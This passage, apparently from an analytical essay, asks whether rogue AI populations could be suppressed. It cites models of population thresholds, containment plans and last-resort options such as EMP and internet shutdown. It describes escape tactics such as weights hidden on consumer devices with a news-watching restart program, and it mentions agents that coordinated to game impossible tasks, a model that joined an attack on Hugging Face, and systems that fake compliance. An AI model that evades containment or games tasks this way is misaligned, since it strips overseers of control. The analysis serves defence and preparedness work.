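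An AI system may have no grievance, or none that anyone can identify. This can be an advantage while a developer still controls the system. The agents that started the message board were mostly trying to pass impossible tasks, so OpenAI could have removed much of their motive by checking the tasks first. A government cannot remove the motive of a population whose goals it does not know. If the population offered a bargain, the government would struggle to check whether the copies it had not found were keeping to it. Near-identical copies might, however, agree on terms more readily than the factions of a guerrilla movement.

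### The cost of attacking and the worst harm

A state that fights insurgents has to stay closer to the law than they do if it wants to keep its legitimacy, as the War College article points out. This restraint does not protect software in the same way, because a government can delete a thousand copies without shelling a town or holding anyone without trial. The argument that we should only manage a threat because we can't defeat it by acceptable means is therefore much weaker for a rogue AI population, and the case for trying to eliminate it early is stronger.

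Attacking a rogue AI population could still hurt people and violate another country's sovereignty, because it might mean shutting down computers that belong to hospitals or foreign companies. Attacks would also be harder to justify morally if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, which is unsettled.

The managed-threat argument depends most on the worst harm a suppressed adversary can do. Past terrorist attacks give some guide to what militants can manage with familiar weapons, but rogue AI has no such record. Generous and colleagues think a powerful rogue AI could threaten the United States on the scale of a hostile state. They point out that leading AI companies acknowledge in their own policies that models might cause "large-scale devastation", for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. These warnings concern future systems, and the paper also says that AI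 did not yet appear to let small groups threaten a nation's survival.

Participants in the 2024 discussion made more cautious claims about rogue systems of roughly human ability. Wijk did not claim that the ability to survive and spread would be enough to do significant damage. Others noted that rogue systems would have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies and would struggle to keep up with them. The rogue systems might catch up, however, if governments or companies slowed their own development.

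A low headcount would also be less reassuring with rogue AIs than with militants. A hundred rogue AI systems could become much more dangerous without adding members if they obtained a more capable model and ran it on the same chips, whereas a hundred militants whom the police keep from recruiting will probably be about as dangerous next year as they are now.

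## What suppressing a rogue AI population would require

To suppress a rogue AI population, a defender has to remove running systems at least as fast as the population adds them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) found in *Ecology of AI Agents* that when AI systems help one another to spread, a small enough population dies out under pressure that a larger one would survive. In that respect, their result is more hopeful than the regrowth equation.

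### A threshold size for growth

Crawley and Tanaka, who work at Harvard and the company NTT Research, count as a member any running AI system that can help to add others. A stored copy does not count until it runs. In each period all the members work on one joint attempt to expand, for example by breaking into servers or recruiting agents that already exist. The population, N, then changes at the rate

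dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

with time measured in periods. Here p(N) is the chance that N cooperating agents succeed, κ is the number of agents that a success adds per existing member, and μ is the share of members that the population loses each period, whether to shutdowns, expired passwords or exhausted budgets. The population grows when κp(N) exceeds μ.

Cooperating agents can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find, so each agent's chance of success, p(N), rises with the population size N. This creates a threshold size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If every agent worked alone, there would be no such threshold, because an agent's chance of success would not depend on how many others there were.

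Suppose, for illustration, that p(N) = 1 − 0.98 × N^(−0.05) and κ = 0.5. One agent succeeds 2% of the time, and each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 3%. If the defender removes 10% of the agents each period, the agents need a 20% chance of success to replace their losses, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Solving p(N) = 0.2 gives N = (0.98/0.8)²⁰, or about 58 agents.

| Share removed each period (μ) | Chance of success needed to break even | Threshold if one agent succeeds 2% of the time | Threshold if one agent succeeds 10% of the time |
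|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | about 5 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 20% | about 58 | about 11 |
| 0.15 | 30% | about 840 | about 150 |
| 0.20 | 40% | about 18,300 | about 3,300 |

Removing a slightly larger share of the agents each period helps the defender a great deal. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the 2% success rate, a population of that size would grow if the defender removed 10% each period but shrink if the defender removed 15%. More capable agents lower the threshold, from 58 to 11 in the second row, but the defender could bring it back to 58 by removing a little over 13% each period instead of 10%.

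A population pushed below the threshold still takes a long time to die out. At a removal rate of 10%, a population of 30 loses about 1.3% of its members in the first period and takes about 87 periods to shrink to one agent. If the defender halves the removal rate during that time, the threshold falls to about 5, and a population still above that size starts growing again.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. They do not offer it as a forecast or claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. The model assumes that chips and passwords never run short, that the share of agents removed stays the same as the population grows, and that useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents. Real defenders might notice a large population more easily, which would raise μ as the population grew.

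The analysis also covers other assumptions about cooperation. If all the agents depend on one communication channel, extra agents eventually add almost nothing, and if the gains from cooperation are also small, no population of any size can grow. If crowding makes large groups less effective, a population might grow only within a limited range of sizes, about 760 to 2,600 agents in one example.

The exponent 0.05, which sets how much cooperation helps, is the least certain number in the worked example. Crawley and Tanaka fitted values between 0.025 and 0.069 to OpenAI's published results on a software-security test, and across that range the threshold of 58 could be anywhere from 19 to about 3,350. Each fit uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the test measured whether agents could exploit known flaws, which is only part of what they would need to do to spread. The case for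 expecting a threshold is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular value.

OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than published security tests have used. Crawley and Tanaka want AI companies to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measure how their hacking ability grows, and re-estimate the threshold for every new model.

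### Containing a system without neutralising it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes an emergency plan that also centres on the danger of relaxing too early. Containment first takes away what a rogue AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The AI may survive containment as long as it cannot act freely. Neutralisation then removes the remaining threat before the authorities restore those resources. Restoring them sooner would probably return the danger to nearly its previous level.

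A rogue AI that expected suppression could prepare for it. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. The restarted system would also have more information about how humans respond.

The measures that Gruetzemacher considers range from isolating a single data centre, through closing cloud regions or parts of the internet, to shutting down power grids. He expects the last of these to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose power permanently. He divides hostile systems into four cases:

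- A nuisance resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain.
- A swarm consists of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices. Each is unsophisticated, but together they are hard to eradicate.
- A recent escapee is highly capable but still depends on a small number of computers that defenders can identify.
- An entrenched rogue AI is highly capable, has spread through critical infrastructure, and has prepared for countermeasures.

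Gruetzemacher argues that the only certain way to prevent a contained AI from returning is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely. For example, a government might restore electricity but keep computer networks disconnected. He thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the AI has already come close to destroying humanity. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost as much confidence, but both options would be enormously expensive.

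Indefinite containment would be a managed-threat doctrine, but it would burden the defender far more than it did in the human cases. Israel and the United States could bomb or raid their enemies while most of their own citizens lived normally. A country that suppressed the AI by disconnecting its own networks would give up much of its economy.

### Three responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide

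In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considers three ways a government could act quickly and on its own against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools that fight the rogue AI. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Deep News' summary of the study, reports that none of the three is reliable and all could do catastrophic collateral damage.

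A government would produce the pulse by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, damaging electronics over a wide area. That would also disable hospitals and water systems, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for an attack. An internet shutdown avoids that danger, but the network has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting it may be practically impossible, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown would still disrupt a rogue AI, although he expects the AI would probably keep spreading.

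Vermeer's third option includes a "hunter-killer" AI that finds and deletes rogue systems, and "digital vermin", programs that multiply quickly and compete with rogue systems for computing resources. Vermeer doubts the vermin could compete well enough. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need as much freedom of action as its target, so the defender might create a second system that nobody controls. 112.ua adds that the rogue AI might turn the hunter to its own advantage. Gruetzemacher would use such tools after containment, when the rogue AI has fewer resources and there is more time to check what the hunter is doing.

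These are last resorts, and we can infer little from their weakness about how hard it would be to suppress a smaller population. Against a few hundred modest agents, a defender could cancel stolen passwords, close cloud accounts and repair the flaws the agents were using. Any of these would raise μ without shutting down a country.

Preparation might also help against much stronger systems. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, it could not guess a long encryption key by trying every possibility. Building on their work, Gruetzemacher recommends physical controls that only a person can operate and cryptographic locks on autonomous machines. A rogue AI would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading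 people to help it, which would give defenders more chances to notice it.

### Lessons from antibiotics and counterinsurgency

Doses of an antibiotic too weak to stop ordinary bacteria favour resistant strains. Chassang concludes from this that weak defences can train rogue agents, which learn to get past them and teach one another how. A defender who removes 10% of a population each period runs this risk, because the remaining agents can study his methods. In the earlier example, a population of 30 would have about 87 periods to learn. If its agents raised their individual success rate from 2% to 10% early on, the threshold would fall to 11 and the population would start to grow.

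This is a reason to prefer a short, overwhelming effort to steady suppression. Chassang concludes that laboratories running experiments under weak security put everyone else at risk. He argues that laboratories that detect serious misbehaviour should limit the agents' reach, find the files those agents created or used, and keep those files away from other agents. He also wants independent oversight of experiments that search for ways round safeguards, scaled to how dangerous the resulting abilities might be, much as biosafety committees review work on pathogens.

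Chassang suggests that AI companies give defenders stronger models for monitoring and intervention than the ones they release widely, much as doctors reserve some antibiotics for infections that resist everything else. Rogue agents could not adapt in advance to a model they had never encountered. But companies earn money by releasing their best models, and a reserve model can also misbehave, as OpenAI's internal research model did in the Hugging Face attack.

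Chassang's proposal to train ordinary agents to report misbehaviour borrows from counterinsurgency, where civilians are more willing to inform on insurgents if the government gives them security and useful services. He would also have the agents preserve evidence and write short, clear reports, and he thinks reporting should remain part of their training even when their tasks change. Agents cannot replace human investigators, though, because a rogue population could flood the system with false reports, and someone has to act on the true ones while they are still useful.

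### The six premises applied to AI

Defenders can defeat a nuisance, and probably a recent escapee, without unacceptable harm or expense, because they can still find the computers it depends on. Merely managing either one would waste the best chance to eliminate it. A swarm is more likely to be out of reach. Crawley and Tanaka's threshold suggests that defenders might end even a swarm without finding every member, provided they keep up the pressure until the last running agents are gone. But they could not be sure that nobody, human or AI, would restart a stored copy. An entrenched rogue AI might be impossible to defeat.

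**Pressure must remove capacity at least as fast as it regrows.** This could be possible for a modest swarm if chip owners checked their customers and defenders automated most of the work. It is least likely when defenders start late. In the example with 10% removal, a population of 100 grows by about 1% a period and a population of 10,000 by about 9%. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

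**Pressure does not leave the adversary more dangerous.** This premise is likely to fail when steady, partial pressure is applied to any population that can learn. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) found a related problem in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which models AI systems that people still control. In the model, evaluators who sometimes make mistakes limit the spread of systems they judge to be self-serving. In one example, honest compliance spreads best when the penalty cuts a system's new copies by between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, systems that only appear to comply do better, because honest ones are still penalised by mistake. Harsh controls could therefore leave more systems in ordinary use that are ready to join a rogue population.

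Defenders can learn too, and one fix to a widely used program protects every computer that installs it. Defenders would have the advantage if they removed all the agents that had encountered a new defence before those agents could share what they had learned. Even then, a rogue population could become more dangerous by obtaining a better model.

**Suppression requires that the worst attack the adversary can still mount be tolerable.** This could hold for agents that can steal only money, data and computing power, since countries already live with criminals who do the same. It fails for systems that could help cause a pandemic or disable power supplies across a continent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can contain, from "strict" loss of control, which ends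 in human extinction. A policy that accepts some harm can accept only bounded losses. Even a small annual risk adds up under such a policy. If a suppressed population had a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance over 50 years would be about 22%.

The abilities that could make an AI impossible to defeat, such as planning far ahead and breaking into well-defended systems, would also make its worst attack too harmful to tolerate. Long-term management is therefore best suited to a widely scattered swarm of AIs with modest abilities.

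Stix and colleagues recommend a form of permanent management for advanced AI, but its purpose is to prevent systems from escaping. They expect society eventually to become vulnerable to a loss of control, and they doubt that developers can rule out every malfunction. They would therefore prepare by holding that vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what AI systems may do, and emergency plans. A managed-threat doctrine for rogue AI would instead accept that escaped systems remain at large.

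**Suppression would require the defender to know how many rogue systems exist, including dormant copies.** Running systems use chips, electricity and network connections, which leave records, unlike an insurgent's private sympathies. Dormant copies use none of these, so a count of running systems can fall to zero while the threat remains. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, then modify and run it where nobody is monitoring, so a defender may not know how many systems to look for. The defender's count is therefore unreliable at every level of capability, though a wrong count matters much less when the systems can do little harm.

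**The public will bear the remaining harm and the costs for as long as needed.** People already pay for security software and put up with botnets that return after takedowns. They would probably also accept the continuing expense and harm involved in suppressing a swarm, even if it meant more monitoring of who rents chips. They would be much less likely to accept years without computer networks.

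Someone also has to bear the burden, and Lo and Zhao's model includes a free-rider problem. In the model, some people check how an AI system has behaved before helping to restore it after a failure, which gives AI systems a reason to behave well. Checking takes effort, so if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who check do worse than those who don't, and checking disappears. If those who check get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

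The model is about rewarding AI systems that help people, so it applies to the cost of suppressing rogue ones only by analogy. Suppose clearing rogue systems from the internet costs one country 5 units a year and prevents 20 units of harm, spread evenly over ten countries. That country gets back only 2, so it would rather leave the work to someone else, although the ten countries together would gain. If 6 of the 20 would have fallen on its own hospitals and banks, the benefit to that country alone would exceed the cost.

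Governments can escape the trap more easily than the people in the model, because they can raise taxes and agree to share the cost. But the agreement would have to last as long as the rogue population did, and a country could undermine it, without breaking any promise, by renting chips to anyone who paid.
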